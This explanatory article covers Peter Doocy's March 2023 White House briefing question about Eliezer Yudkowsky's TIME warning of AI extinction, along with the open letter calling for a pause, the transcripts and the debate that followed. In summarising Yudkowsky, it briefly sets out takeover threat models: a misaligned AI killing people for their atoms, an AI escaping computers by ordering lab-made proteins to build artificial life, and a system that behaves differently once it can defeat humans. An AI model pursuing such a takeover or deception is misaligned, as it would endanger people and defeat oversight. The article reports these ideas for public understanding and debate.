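# Peter Doocy's White House question about Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI extinction warning (March 2023)

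## The open letter and Yudkowsky's article in TIME

On 30 March 2023 Peter Doocy, a White House correspondent for Fox News, asked press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre about a prediction that artificial intelligence would kill everyone on Earth. Fox News reported that she laughed, remarked on Doocy's delivery and said the Biden administration had "a comprehensive process in place". The prediction came from an opinion piece published in TIME the day before by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who had spent about two decades warning about machines more intelligent than people.

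OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4 on 14 March, about two weeks before the article and the question. GPT-4, a language model (a program that learns from enormous amounts of text and writes text in reply), did strikingly well on standardised exams. The large technology companies were openly competing with one another. In February Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, had said of Google that he wanted "people to know that we made them dance". Yudkowsky quoted the remark in TIME as a sign of how lightly the industry took the danger.

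Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to TIME's contributor page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he is a decision theorist who leads MIRI's research and has worked since 2001 on aligning artificial general intelligence. Aligning here means getting a machine with broad, human-level abilities to pursue what people actually want. Many regard him as a founder of the field.

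According to MIRI's own history, Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he had concluded that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute turned most of its research to that. It worked on the underlying mathematics for much of the 2010s, grew pessimistic around 2020, and in 2023 shifted much of its effort to warning the public about AI.

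### The open letter

Yudkowsky was replying to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose co-founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, but most people first heard of it a week later. On 29 March, Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signers, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and two of the best-known scientists in AI, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Someone had shared the text on social media before the embargo ended, and pranksters added false names to the list. The number of signatures eventually passed 31,000.

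The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Research on existing systems could continue. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and if the labs did not begin it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, checked by independent auditors, to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm from AI, and public funding for safety research.

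The letter's signers asked whether to let machines fill people's information channels with propaganda, whether to automate away fulfilling jobs, and whether to build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter does not use the word "extinction".

In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff conceded that the coordination they wanted would "undoubtedly take longer" than six months. They hoped that a pause would build political will for the remaining work, and they suspected that the labs would welcome one but felt competitive pressure to carry on. They suggested judging whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4" by the total computation used in its training run, and stopping runs above some threshold.

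Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. He wrote in TIME that he respected everyone who had, and that a six-month moratorium would be better than none. But he thought the letter understated the danger and was "asking for too little to solve it".

### The argument of the TIME article

TIME ran Yudkowsky's article on 29 March under the headline "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". The open letter referred to "human-competitive" AI, meaning systems that can match people at many tasks. Yudkowsky began by arguing that the danger starts with superhuman AI, which outperforms humans at essentially all intellectual work. He wrote that nobody can calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lie, and that a lab might cross one without noticing. If that is right, a lab cannot safely plan to continue until it sees trouble and then stop.

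A modern AI's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts a vast array of numbers until the outputs score well, rather than from instructions that programmers write line by line. The people who train it cannot tell from those numbers what the system is aiming at. Yudkowsky granted that someone could in principle build an AI that cares about people and other sentient life, "but we are not ready and do not currently know how". He argued that an AI without that care could kill people without malice, because they are "made of atoms it can use for something else".

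Yudkowsky expected humanity to lose a conflict with a superhuman AI. He compared it to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player, and to the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. He also argued that an AI initially confined to computers could still do harm, because laboratories already make proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences, and the AI could use those proteins to build artificial life forms.

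The least developed part of the article is its case that a superhuman AI would pursue goals of its own, and that those goals would be badly wrong and not just slightly off. Yudkowsky gave TIME's readers little reason to think so beyond a remark that the danger is inherent in systems that "optimize hard" for some outcome. MIRI has since set out the steps separately in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which argues that AI progress does not stop at the human level, that superhuman systems will very likely behave in a goal-directed way, that the goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building such systems would then be lethal. Someone who doubts any one of these claims can accept the others and still not expect extinction.

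The article is stronger on trial and error. Engineers usually learn from failure. When a bridge falls, investigators find out why, and the next bridge is better. Yudkowsky argued that the first serious failure with superhuman AI would leave nobody alive to learn from it, so the first serious attempt has to succeed. He added that if anyone held the field to the standards for an ordinary road bridge, "the entire field would be shut down tomorrow". His argument depends heavily on how much engineers can learn from weaker systems. Those systems give engineers useful practice if they fail in the same ways as the dangerous ones would, but not if a system behaves differently once it is capable enough to defeat humans.

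This is why six months seemed so short to Yudkowsky. He wrote that the field had taken more than sixty years to get from the first ideas about artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense of "not killing literally everyone", could reasonably take at least half as long. He saw no sign that anyone was using the time. He said that OpenAI intended to have some future AI do the alignment work and that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had no plan. He also wrote that many researchers privately expected a catastrophe but believed others would continue if they quit. The institute had made a similar point about competitive pressure, but Yudkowsky went further and concluded that people outside the industry would have to stop it.

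The sentence that Doocy read out comes near the start of the article. Yudkowsky wrote that many researchers "steeped in these issues", including himself, expect that "the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI ...". The forecast was about a kind of system that did not yet exist, and did not apply to GPT-4. Yudkowsky also thought people could survive if they first acquired the necessary preparation and scientific understanding.

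Within those limits he was very confident. He called the result "the obvious thing that would happen", and towards the end of the article he dropped the hedge: "If we go ahead on this everyone will die". Some readers in the AI-risk community objected that no existing argument was rigorous enough to justify saying this without stating any uncertainty, and that his view was extreme even among specialists. Estimates cited by Bensinger and colleagues partly support the second point. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at one point thought 10% was a reasonable figure for the chance of AI wiping out humanity within twenty years, which would not make extinction the most likely result, though in April 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was above 50%. Yudkowsky has not softened his position since. According to The Decoder, the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which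 he wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, contains a version of his warning that keeps the condition about current techniques but drops the words "most likely".

Yudkowsky noted that none of this depends on machines being conscious. Consciousness was a separate moral concern for him, because people understand these systems so poorly that they might create a mind with rights without knowing it.

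### What he asked governments to do

Yudkowsky wanted an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large new training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He said he might exempt AI that worked only on biology and never learned from internet text, but would drop the exemption if it complicated matters. He wanted governments to close the large clusters of GPUs, the specialised chips on which companies train AI. He said they should also cap the computing power that anyone may use for training, and lower the cap over the years because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. He also wanted them to track every GPU sold and make international agreements to keep the work from moving abroad.

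He then turned to enforcement, in the passage that drew the most anger. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, he wrote, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Nuclear powers within the alliance should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if stopping large training runs required it.

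Some critics said that Yudkowsky had called for nuclear strikes, but the article does not support this. Its phrase about running a risk of nuclear exchange means going ahead even though the other side may retaliate. In a note of 31 March, Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this and still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. Other critics said that he had called for violence. That disagreement is partly about what the word means. Yudkowsky replied that all law ultimately rests on force, that he had been frank about the consequences, and that in ordinary speech "violence" does not cover the lawful use of force by states.

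The better objection is that a treaty binds only the countries that sign it, so an airstrike on a country that refused to sign looks more like preventive war than enforcement. Yudkowsky conceded that such a policy would be extraordinary, and cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. He thought a plan that needed every country's consent could not work. He also said he did not expect governments to adopt his proposal. In 2026, Liron Shapira debated Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes with John Alioto, and defended it as having the same structure as any other proposal for international law.

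### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

In her answers, Jean-Pierre would point to the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had published in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The *Blueprint* sets out five principles to address problems that people had already run into. Hiring and credit software had reproduced old biases, systems used in patient care had proved unreliable, and companies had tracked people without their knowledge.

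- Safe and effective systems. Developers should test a system before they release it and monitor it afterwards, and should be prepared to withdraw it or never release it.
- Algorithmic discrimination protections. A system should not disfavour people because of race, sex, age, disability or any other characteristic that the law protects.
- Data privacy. Designers should collect only the data that the purpose strictly requires, and should respect people's decisions about its use.
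- Notice and explanation. People should know when an automated system is in use, and why it reached a result that affects them.
- Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback. Where appropriate, people should be able to opt out, and to reach a human being who can put an error right.

The Blueprint covers automated systems that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, including much software far simpler than GPT-4. In its disclaimer, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy calls the document a white paper that is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy", and adds that national security and defence need other safeguards.

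None of the five principles mentions extinction or superhuman AI. The first comes closest, since it recognizes that a system may be too unsafe to release. But a developer makes that decision after building the system, and Yudkowsky feared that a superhuman AI would act before anyone released it.

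## What was said in the briefing room

Jean-Pierre briefed reporters from 2:32 to 3:28 p.m. on Thursday 30 March. According to the official transcript, the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she began with Russia's detention of Evan Gershkovich, an American reporter for the Wall Street Journal, on espionage charges that she called ridiculous, the deaths of three nine-year-olds in a school shooting in Nashville that week, and the deaths of nine soldiers from Fort Campbell in an accident. Much of the briefing was about Russia, guns, the banks and the budget. AI came up about 43 minutes in, and only Doocy asked about it. His exchange with Jean-Pierre lasted two and a half minutes, according to the time stamps in Roll Call's *Press Briefing* (2023).

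Just before Doocy's question, Jean-Pierre called on a reporter named George, who said his was "not a life-or-death question" but he had to ask it on baseball's Opening Day. Biden had not thrown out the first pitch for the third year, and George wanted to know whether he would go to a game that season. Jean-Pierre agreed that it was not life or death, laughed, and said she had nothing to announce. Within about ninety seconds of George's remark, Doocy raised the warning that everyone would die. The White House transcript mistakenly gives George's opening line to Jean-Pierre, so she seems to introduce the question and then agree with herself. The transcript by the transcription company Rev (2023) gives the line to George.

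### The exchange

Doocy began with the open letter. He said that a thousand of "the world's smartest people" were warning of profound risks to society and humanity and wanted the government to regulate AI. "Will you?" he asked. He described part of the letter fairly but left out the signers' main demand, the pause.

Jean-Pierre checked that he meant the letter released the day before, then gave her longest answer of the exchange. She said the letter raised challenges that the administration had already addressed in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document from October 2022 containing "principles and practices AI creators can use". She added that "a comprehensive process" was under way to give the federal government a cohesive approach to AI, and that she had nothing to announce. She did not say yes or no, and the Blueprint's voluntary principles are not regulation. She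 also did not say who was running the process or when it would finish.

"Announcements aside", Doocy said, an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was saying that without an indefinite pause on AI development "literally everyone on Earth will die". He told Jean-Pierre that he was quoting, and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The White House transcript records laughter, then a laugh from Jean-Pierre as she began to reply. "Your delivery, Peter, is quite — it's quite something", she said.

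That remark was about Doocy's manner, and he tried again, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" The transcriber marked no laughter here. Jean-Pierre replied that all she could say was that a comprehensive process was in place. She mentioned the October blueprint again and added, "We have seen the letter. We understand what their concerns are." But Doocy was no longer asking about the letter, which Yudkowsky had not signed. Nothing in Jean-Pierre's answers shows that she knew of Yudkowsky's article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), which TIME datelined 6:01 p.m. on 29 March, about 21 hours before Doocy quoted it.

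Doocy then asked whether President Biden was worried that AI "could become self-aware". The transcriber again marked no laughter after the question. Jean-Pierre cited the comprehensive process once more and said, "We are taking this very seriously." She said she did not want to get ahead of "our findings", but the federal government would handle the risks of AI cohesively, "as you just laid out in a very dramatic way". Taken literally, this includes human extinction among the risks the process was meant to cover, but she was improvising, so her exact wording is weak evidence of what she meant. People laughed after she said "But clearly", and she never finished the sentence.

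Doocy asked whether anything was more dramatic than "literally everyone on Earth will die", and people laughed again. Jean-Pierre agreed that it was "pretty dramatic", to more laughter. She said it was time to move on, and thanked him "for the drama".

The next reporter apologised for raising "a little more serious topic" and asked whether American officials had been able to see Gershkovich, a fellow journalist jailed in Russia. The reporter seems to have heard the previous two minutes as light relief. But the phrase is not evidence of what the reporter thought of the prediction itself, since almost anyone would say something similar before bringing up a jailed colleague in a room that had just been laughing.

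Jean-Pierre had said "comprehensive process" five times and mentioned the blueprint three times. She never said whether the prediction was true, false or crazy, whether Biden was worried, or whether the administration would regulate AI. She handled much graver questions the same way that afternoon, although those did not draw laughter as the AI questions had. When a reporter asked whether the administration considered Gershkovich wrongfully held, she answered that the State Department had a process and "we're going to let that process move forward". She also had nothing to share on trade tariffs against Mexico or on a campaign to reform the Levinson Act, a law on Americans wrongfully detained abroad. Her evasiveness is therefore weak evidence that the White House thought little of extinction risk.

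### Where the laughter fell

The White House transcriber marked laughter seven times in the 56-minute briefing, five of them during the exchange on AI. (The other two come at the baseball question and near the end, when Jean-Pierre told two reporters to decide between themselves who would speak.) Only one of the five marks names Jean-Pierre. The other four don't identify who laughed, so it could have been her, Doocy or anyone else present. Asher (2023) wrote in the Independent report *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* that she chuckled "as did several other people". Briefings are for the press, so those people may well have been journalists rather than officials, and Jean-Pierre is the only member of the administration who can confidently be said to have laughed.

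The transcripts differ on when the laughter started. The official one marks it after Doocy asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling About Slaughter* marks one laugh earlier, right after he read the words "literally everyone on earth will die", and another after the question. If Mediaite is right, some people laughed at the prediction, or at the way Doocy read it, before he added his understated question.

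The other transcripts do not settle the question. Roll Call has the same laughter marks as the White House and may have copied them. Rev marked no laughter anywhere in the exchange, not even Jean-Pierre's, so the lack of a mark there is not evidence either way. The official transcriber may also have heard one long laugh and put a single mark at the end of Doocy's turn. The video is better evidence than any of the transcripts.

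Later in the exchange, people laughed directly after the words "literally everyone on Earth will die", but by then Doocy and Jean-Pierre were bantering about how dramatic he had been. The official transcriber marked no laughter after "But is it?" or after the question about self-awareness, the two moments when Doocy was most plainly asking for an answer.

The transcripts don't show why anybody laughed. People laugh at a deadpan delivery, at a claim they find absurd, and when they are uneasy, and a transcriber writes the same word each time. Jean-Pierre's remarks are slightly better evidence, because she talked about Doocy's delivery and his drama and never called the prediction silly. That is consistent with her laughing at him rather than at the idea, but also with her having no answer ready and finding it easier to talk about him. Advocates and critics later interpreted the laughter with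 more confidence than the transcripts justify.

### Doocy's version of the prediction

Doocy quoted six of Yudkowsky's words exactly. The rest of the sentence was his own, and it changed the claim.

Doocy named the institute but not Yudkowsky or TIME. He also attributed the forecast to "an expert", whereas Yudkowsky had written that many researchers, himself included, expected it. This made the forecast sound less widely shared, although TIME's readers had only Yudkowsky's word for what the other researchers believed.

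Doocy also left out "most likely". The omission is less important because Yudkowsky insisted in his next sentence in TIME that he did not mean "maybe possibly some remote chance". Still, the qualifier would have let listeners ask how likely and why, instead of mostly leaving them to believe or reject the claim that everyone "will die".

The larger change was to the condition. Yudkowsky wrote that everyone would probably die if somebody built superhuman AI under anything like current circumstances. In Doocy's version, everyone would die unless AI development was paused indefinitely. That would mean extinction without a pause even if nobody managed to build a superhuman system for a century, or if researchers learned to make one safe first. Yudkowsky's statement does not imply extinction in either case.

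Neither Doocy nor Jean-Pierre mentioned superhuman AI, which in Yudkowsky's article is the step between current programs and extinction. A viewer who knew AI mainly as ChatGPT would have heard that work on similar programs was about to kill the entire human race, which is much stranger than the article's claim and easier to laugh at.

Doocy's version is a poor paraphrase of the sentence he was quoting from, but it is a tolerable one-line summary of the whole article, and a reporter has only a few seconds to ask a question. Yudkowsky did want an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium, and he ended the article by writing that everyone would die if people went ahead.

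His question about self-awareness was even further from Yudkowsky's argument, which does not depend on machines being conscious. The chess program Stockfish wins without being self-aware, and an AI could outplan humanity without having anything that anyone would call a mind. A self-aware AI that was weak, or that cared about people, would not pose this kind of threat.

Doocy may still have got the idea from the article, since Yudkowsky discussed self-awareness in an aside several paragraphs long. He wrote that most people who thought about these issues fifty years earlier would have drawn a line at an AI that spoke fluently, said it was self-aware and demanded rights. He thought the industry had already crossed that line. He accepted that the systems of 2023 were probably just imitating such talk from their training data. But he thought that if GPT-5 was as big a step as GPT-4 had been, nobody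 would be able to justify even "probably not self-aware".

Yudkowsky connected self-awareness to safety indirectly. He argued that if developers cannot tell whether they have made a self-aware machine, they do not know what they are doing, and that is dangerous in itself. Doocy's question came straight after the extinction quotation, which made it sound as if the machine would become self-aware and then turn on people.

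### The first news reports

Mediaite treated the episode as comedy. Its headline included the phrase "Slaughter of All Life On Earth In Robot Apocalypse", and it reported that Doocy drew "laughs and a compliment" from Jean-Pierre. It also combined his two questions, describing them as about the end of life on Earth "at the hands of self-aware machines".

Asher's report, published on Saturday 1 April, is more sober and quotes the open letter at some length, but several details are wrong. Asher wrote that the White House had seen "the letter from the institute" when the only institute named so far was MIRI, though Asher later correctly wrote that the Future of Life Institute had issued it. Asher also wrote that Jean-Pierre said a "comprehensive blueprint" had been in place since October, but she had spoken of a finished blueprint and an unfinished process. Most misleadingly, Asher put quotation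 marks around the clause about an indefinite pause, as if the expert had written it. The words were Doocy's and do not appear in the TIME article.

The briefing took place on Thursday, but Mediaite and Asher both put it on Friday. Jean-Pierre closed the briefing by wishing everyone a great weekend, which may explain the mistake.

Doocy's employer, Fox News, published the fullest account. *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identified Yudkowsky and quoted his full sentence, restoring "most likely" and the condition about superhuman AI. It also reported that Jean-Pierre had referred Fox to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security and foreign policy, which had not commented after more than 24 hours.

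The council had not avoided Doocy's question, because Fox sent its request before he asked it. An earlier Fox News story, *Elon Musk’s call to pause AI developments ‘exactly correct’*, gives the time of the request as Wednesday morning, the day before the briefing and several hours before TIME published Yudkowsky's article. Fox had asked about the rapid development of AI, federal regulation and the call for a moratorium. The council's silence suggests that the White House had no public position on a pause ready that week, but it doesn't show what officials thought of the extinction forecast. The timing may also explain why Jean-Pierre's opening answer on the letter was so smooth, since she had known for a day that Fox was interested in the subject.

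For the same story, Fox News also spoke to members of Congress. Their positions were not much more developed than the White House's, and none of them mentioned extinction in the remarks Fox printed. Senator Mike Rounds wanted AI to meet the same standards of ethics and privacy as other activities. Senator Michael Bennet could imagine a new agency "in the long run", but expected the industry to police itself for the time being. Representative Ken Buck worried about propaganda and the power of the big technology companies. Senator JD Vance thought it was "way too early" to say what Congress should do.

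## How advocates and critics read the laughter

A clip of the exchange was circulating by the next morning. Many people who already feared AI saw a serious warning being laughed off at the White House, though some of them were also delighted that anyone had asked. A few people who thought Yudkowsky was badly wrong did not find it funny either, because they worried that the public might believe him.

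### The comparison with Don't Look Up

On the morning of 31 March, Greg Colbourn wrote that the clip was "like something straight out of the film Don't Look Up". He hoped that, unlike in the film, people would heed the warning. Colbourn was commenting on a copy of Yudkowsky's article posted on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity.

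Don't Look Up is a 2021 satire directed by Adam McKay. Two astronomers discover a comet heading for Earth, large enough to end civilisation, and try to make people care. They go on television, where one of the presenters asks whether it will hit his ex-wife's house on the New Jersey coast, because he would like it to. Later a technology magnate proposes to mine the comet for its metals. McKay and his co-writer, the journalist David Sirota, had climate change in mind.

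The film's television scene is the closest match to the briefing. Doocy read out a prediction that everyone would die, people laughed, and Jean-Pierre complimented him on his delivery. No other reporter followed up. The clip will probably remind people who think the prediction is likely true of the film, and Mediaite's headline about a robot apocalypse is similar in tone to the film's script.

Max Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute, used the same comparison for the world's response to AI in general. "Sadly, I now feel that we're living the movie", he wrote in a passage that Futurism quoted. He replaced the comet with "unaligned superintelligence", meaning superhuman AI with the wrong goals.

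### What the film's co-writer said

In 2026 Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about extinction from AI, put the comparison to Sirota in *I Challenged DON’T LOOK UP’s Screenwriter to Look Up At AGI*, telling him, "I'm in the position of the scientists". Sirota had already interviewed Tegmark on the podcast Lever Time about the proposed pause. The episode's summary called the probability of AI becoming the Terminator "small!"

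Sirota agreed with much of what he heard. He found the idea of superintelligence "genuinely terrifying", partly because of how humans have treated less intelligent species, and he could not understand why politicians were barely discussing it. Shapira's video cuts to the White House clip just after Sirota says that every science-fiction film starts with a scientist nobody listens to.

Sirota never mentions the clip, though, and he may not have seen it when they spoke. When he said that he felt "inside of our movie", he was complaining about the Trump administration's attempts to deregulate AI and to stop the states from regulating it. He blamed the neglect on short-term profit and the fear that China would get ahead, rather than on a failure to take the end of the world seriously.

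The clip is a little unfair to Jean-Pierre. Shapira's version joins parts of three separate answers, so she goes straight from "Your delivery, Peter" to saying she had seen the letter, then to the October blueprint and not wanting to get ahead of "our findings". It leaves out the two questions Doocy asked in between and her statement that "We are taking this very seriously". She was evasive that afternoon, but the edit makes her appear to dismiss the whole subject in a single answer.

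Sirota disagreed with Shapira about how likely the disaster is, saying "I ultimately am not a doomer". His reason, which he admitted was off the cuff, was that people had lived with nuclear weapons for about eighty years without blowing up the world. Shapira objected that a world about to blow itself up would also have a history of near misses, and Sirota conceded the point. Sirota still expected any catastrophe to come more slowly than in a film, leaving some time to react. He also had faith that clever people could build an "off button" for AI, though he allowed that this might be naive.

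Sirota told Shapira that his probability of doom was "way higher than 10%", but the figure covered every possible cause, not just AI. When Shapira asked what would most likely be the cause if humans were extinct by 2100, Sirota replied that he might have said AI a few weeks earlier, but the crisis over Iran had made him more worried about nuclear war. He said that he was no technologist and did not feel qualified to judge how real the prospect of superintelligence was. He had meant the film as a warning rather than a prediction.

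### How far the comparison holds

Sirota's modesty points to the main problem with the analogy, which is that nobody has been able to measure the danger from superhuman AI the way astronomers can measure a comet's path and check each other's calculations. The audience of *Don't Look Up* knows almost from the start that the scientists are right, so everyone who laughs at them looks foolish. Yudkowsky's forecast, by contrast, depends on a series of arguments about what goals such a system would have and whether anyone could control it, and informed people reject some of those arguments.

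Tegmark cited a survey in which, he said, half of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction. The figure is alarming, but it comes from a poll of opinions, and by the same account the other half put the chance below 10%. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a persistent critic of such warnings, thought even less of the survey, and in *The AI Dilemma’s Panic-as-a-Business* (2023) listed "dubious survey stats" among the ways campaigners frighten people.

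Comparing the briefing to the film therefore assumes that catastrophe is certain, which is disputed. The comparison works better without that assumption. If astronomers announced a one-in-ten chance of a comet strike, laughing would still be a strange response, and a government would want to know much more by the end of the day. Sirota's account of the film supports this weaker version of the comparison. He told Shapira that the film was "fundamentally not about" climate change or AI, but about whether a society can still concentrate on what matters.

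Even so, Jean-Pierre's situation differed from that of the film's politicians. The film's astronomers bring their findings to the White House in person, whereas Jean-Pierre heard one sentence from a reporter who did not name its author and garbled the condition attached to it. She may have deserved criticism for not asking what the expert meant, but nobody had shown her any evidence to ignore.

Shapira himself raised another difference. Nobody needs a comet, but he uses AI every day in his work as a programmer and considers today's systems good for the world. He thought this made AI a harder problem than climate change, because solar power can replace coal but he could see no substitute for AI. AI's usefulness also makes the people who hesitate less ridiculous than the characters in the film.

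### An idea reaches the White House

Four minutes after comparing the clip to *Don't Look Up*, Colbourn commented that things seemed to be going "at least a bit better" than Yudkowsky had expected a month before. Colbourn evidently saw no conflict between the two remarks, since nobody would have asked the question a month earlier, even though the White House had laughed at it.

Others on the forum had similar thoughts, and one started a discussion about the widening "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can put forward in public without seeming absurd. The user listed Doocy's question alongside the open letter and the TIME article, and asked how best to use the sudden attention. In reply, one person urged organisations to use whatever political influence they had straight away, arguing that public interest is fickle and that most people had not yet decided what to think.

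This was close to Yudkowsky's own reason for writing. In an interview on 30 March, the day of the briefing, he said he had thought governments very unlikely to adopt a treaty restricting AI. But friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry responded to the danger by saying that perhaps nobody should build such a thing. He had assumed the idea had no popular support, and now thought he might have been wrong. He said it seemed foolish and undignified not even to try saying what ought to be done, and that he had no cleverer plan than that. When the interviewer asked whether anyone in government had ever contacted him in a way that suggested they broadly understood the problem, he said no.

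The question was a partial success for Yudkowsky, who wanted ordinary people to hear the claim. A correspondent for a large television network read it out less than a day after TIME published it. TIME mentioned the briefing when it later profiled Yudkowsky. Speaking about an earlier podcast appearance, he told the magazine that he had thought of himself as "a tiny voice shouting into the void" and was surprised to find an audience. Yudkowsky, Doocy and Jean-Pierre appear to have said little afterwards about why people laughed.

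Readers of the article disagreed about how new the debate was to people in power. One claimed that no world leader had known it existed until that week. Another gave a long list of counterexamples. Barack Obama had discussed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence with Wired magazine in 2016, and a report from his White House that year cited work by MIRI. Hillary Clinton had written about the subject in her memoir. Elon Musk had warned a meeting of American governors about it in 2017, and Boris Johnson had given a speech in 2021 quoting Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on threats to human survival.

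The second reader was right about the facts. But the Obama report only partly supports that reader's case, because it agreed with what it described as the industry consensus that AI with general human abilities was at least decades away. Officials had heard of the problem and could reasonably put it aside. Doocy added a demand for an answer, on camera, when millions of people had just tried ChatGPT. His question brought extinction risk to the press briefing on 30 March, so "Extinction risk reached the White House" overstates what happened that day.

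The optimists also tended to seize on very small signs. The person who had posted Yudkowsky's article on the forum at first feared that it would alienate people and make the field lose its credibility. On 31 March the same person reported that things had "blown up way more than I expected" and began to hope for far more investment in alignment, partly because Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, had started following Yudkowsky on Twitter.

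Another forum member, who writes as lilly, offered better evidence. Lilly sent Yudkowsky's article to four friends who did not work on AI and had no connection with effective altruism. All four favoured slowing down or adding safeguards, but two found the article overwrought and said its argument was missing steps. One could not see why an AI would want anybody's atoms. Four friends of a forum member don't represent the public, but their reactions suggest that people can dislike the tone of a warning and still accept part of it. Some of the people who laughed may have reacted the same way.

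One blogger who shares most of Yudkowsky's worries, but not his confidence, considered whether the bluntness of Yudkowsky's article had helped. He thought the White House question was evidence that it had, even if the response resembled a scene from Don't Look Up. He would still have left out the article's two most quoted sentences, including the one about airstrikes, but admitted that it was hard to know which parts of a bold statement make it effective.

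Doocy did not quote the passage about airstrikes at the briefing, so the exchange does not support the idea that Yudkowsky needed it to get attention. The words Doocy did quote, "literally everyone on Earth will die", are about the bluntest in the article. They brought the claim into the briefing, but they were also the words that people laughed at. A milder sentence might have drawn a more serious reply, or Doocy might not have read it out at all.

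### The warning as the danger

On 10 April an essayist with a technical background, who covers AI and regularly talks to people in the field, looked back at the briefing and "saw nothing to chuckle at". The essayist was no pessimist and, according to RealClearBooks' *Open the AI Doors*, worried that "overly dire warnings" could lead people to pause or halt a technology with immense potential to improve their lives. On this view, the people in the room were wrong to treat the prediction as harmless. The essayist also attributed the laughter to the press corps, while many advocates attributed it to the White House.

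Others who wanted AI development to go ahead shared the concern without mentioning the briefing. Four days earlier, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank that favours free markets, had published *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), which argued that people most needed a pause on "dystopian AI thinking".

This is a serious objection, because a delay also does harm. In an online argument over Yudkowsky's article, one reader put the risk of ruin from AI at about 1%. He thought heavy restrictions could hold back life-extending medicine for years or decades, leading to between hundreds of millions and billions of deaths. Another reader answered that a 1% chance of killing eight billion people already comes to 80 million expected deaths.

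If both figures are right and only people now alive count, the case for delay fails. At a 50% risk, expected deaths come to four billion, and the case for delay easily succeeds. The second reader also wanted to count the children who would never be born, which favours caution even at low probabilities. The first reader's estimate of what medicine would lose is at least as speculative as anyone's estimate of extinction. Most of the disagreement is about the size of the risk, and calling a warning "overly dire" assumes that the risk is smaller than the warning claims.

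Shapira answers the charge that he is hostile to technology by saying that he also expects enormous benefits. He told Sirota that the economy could be twenty times larger if people survive the next decade or so. He puts the chance of doom at 50% and wants a treaty that would let governments stop development together if things got out of hand.

"Instead of out-of-control AI, we have out-of-control panic", wrote Weiss-Blatt, who had written a book on the backlash against technology companies, in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* on 14 April. She expected tabloids to run headlines about psycho chatbots, but she objected that TIME and the New York Times had, in her view, begun to do much the same for a more respectable audience. She accused Yudkowsky of making a career out of fear, with no evidence for his scenarios. On a podcast a few days before, she had argued that such people were distracting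 the public from the real problems with AI.

Weiss-Blatt did not discuss Doocy's question, but it fits her complaint fairly well. A magazine published a frightening claim, and within a day a television correspondent repeated the most frightening part of it without mentioning that other experts disagreed. But the people in the room showed no sign of panic, so the briefing is poor evidence that the media were causing hysteria that week.

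She was less careful with Yudkowsky's article than her own standards required. She wrote that TIME had published "Be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as if that clause from late in the article were its headline. She also moved from the open letter's six-month pause to "data centers should be bombed", leaving out the treaty that the bombing was supposed to enforce.

Her argument about motives has two parts that do not fit together very well. She held that OpenAI profits when its chief executive, Sam Altman, talks about the dangers of AI, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. That may be true of Altman, but it cannot explain Yudkowsky, who wanted governments to shut down the computers on which OpenAI depends. She explained people like him separately, saying that the panic itself is the product. MIRI does need donors, so the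 suspicion is fair, but an interest in a conclusion does not make it false. Yann LeCun, whom Techdirt quoted as calling the doomers' rhetoric "dangerous and unethical", was then chief AI scientist at Meta, a company with much to lose from a moratorium.

She also quoted the sceptic Michael Shermer, who told Yudkowsky that people were far more likely to die from lightning, bee stings or burning nightwear than from AI. Advocates can easily reply that past death rates are a good guide to the risk from bee stings but no guide to the risk from a machine that nobody has built yet.

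Some advocates also feared that warnings could do harm. Brian Tomasik, writing on the forum on 31 March, thought that alarming the public and governments was the most plausible way to slow AI down. But he saw a danger that if AI kept improving and nothing terrible happened for a few years, people might decide that the doomsayers had overreacted, making the next alarm harder to raise.

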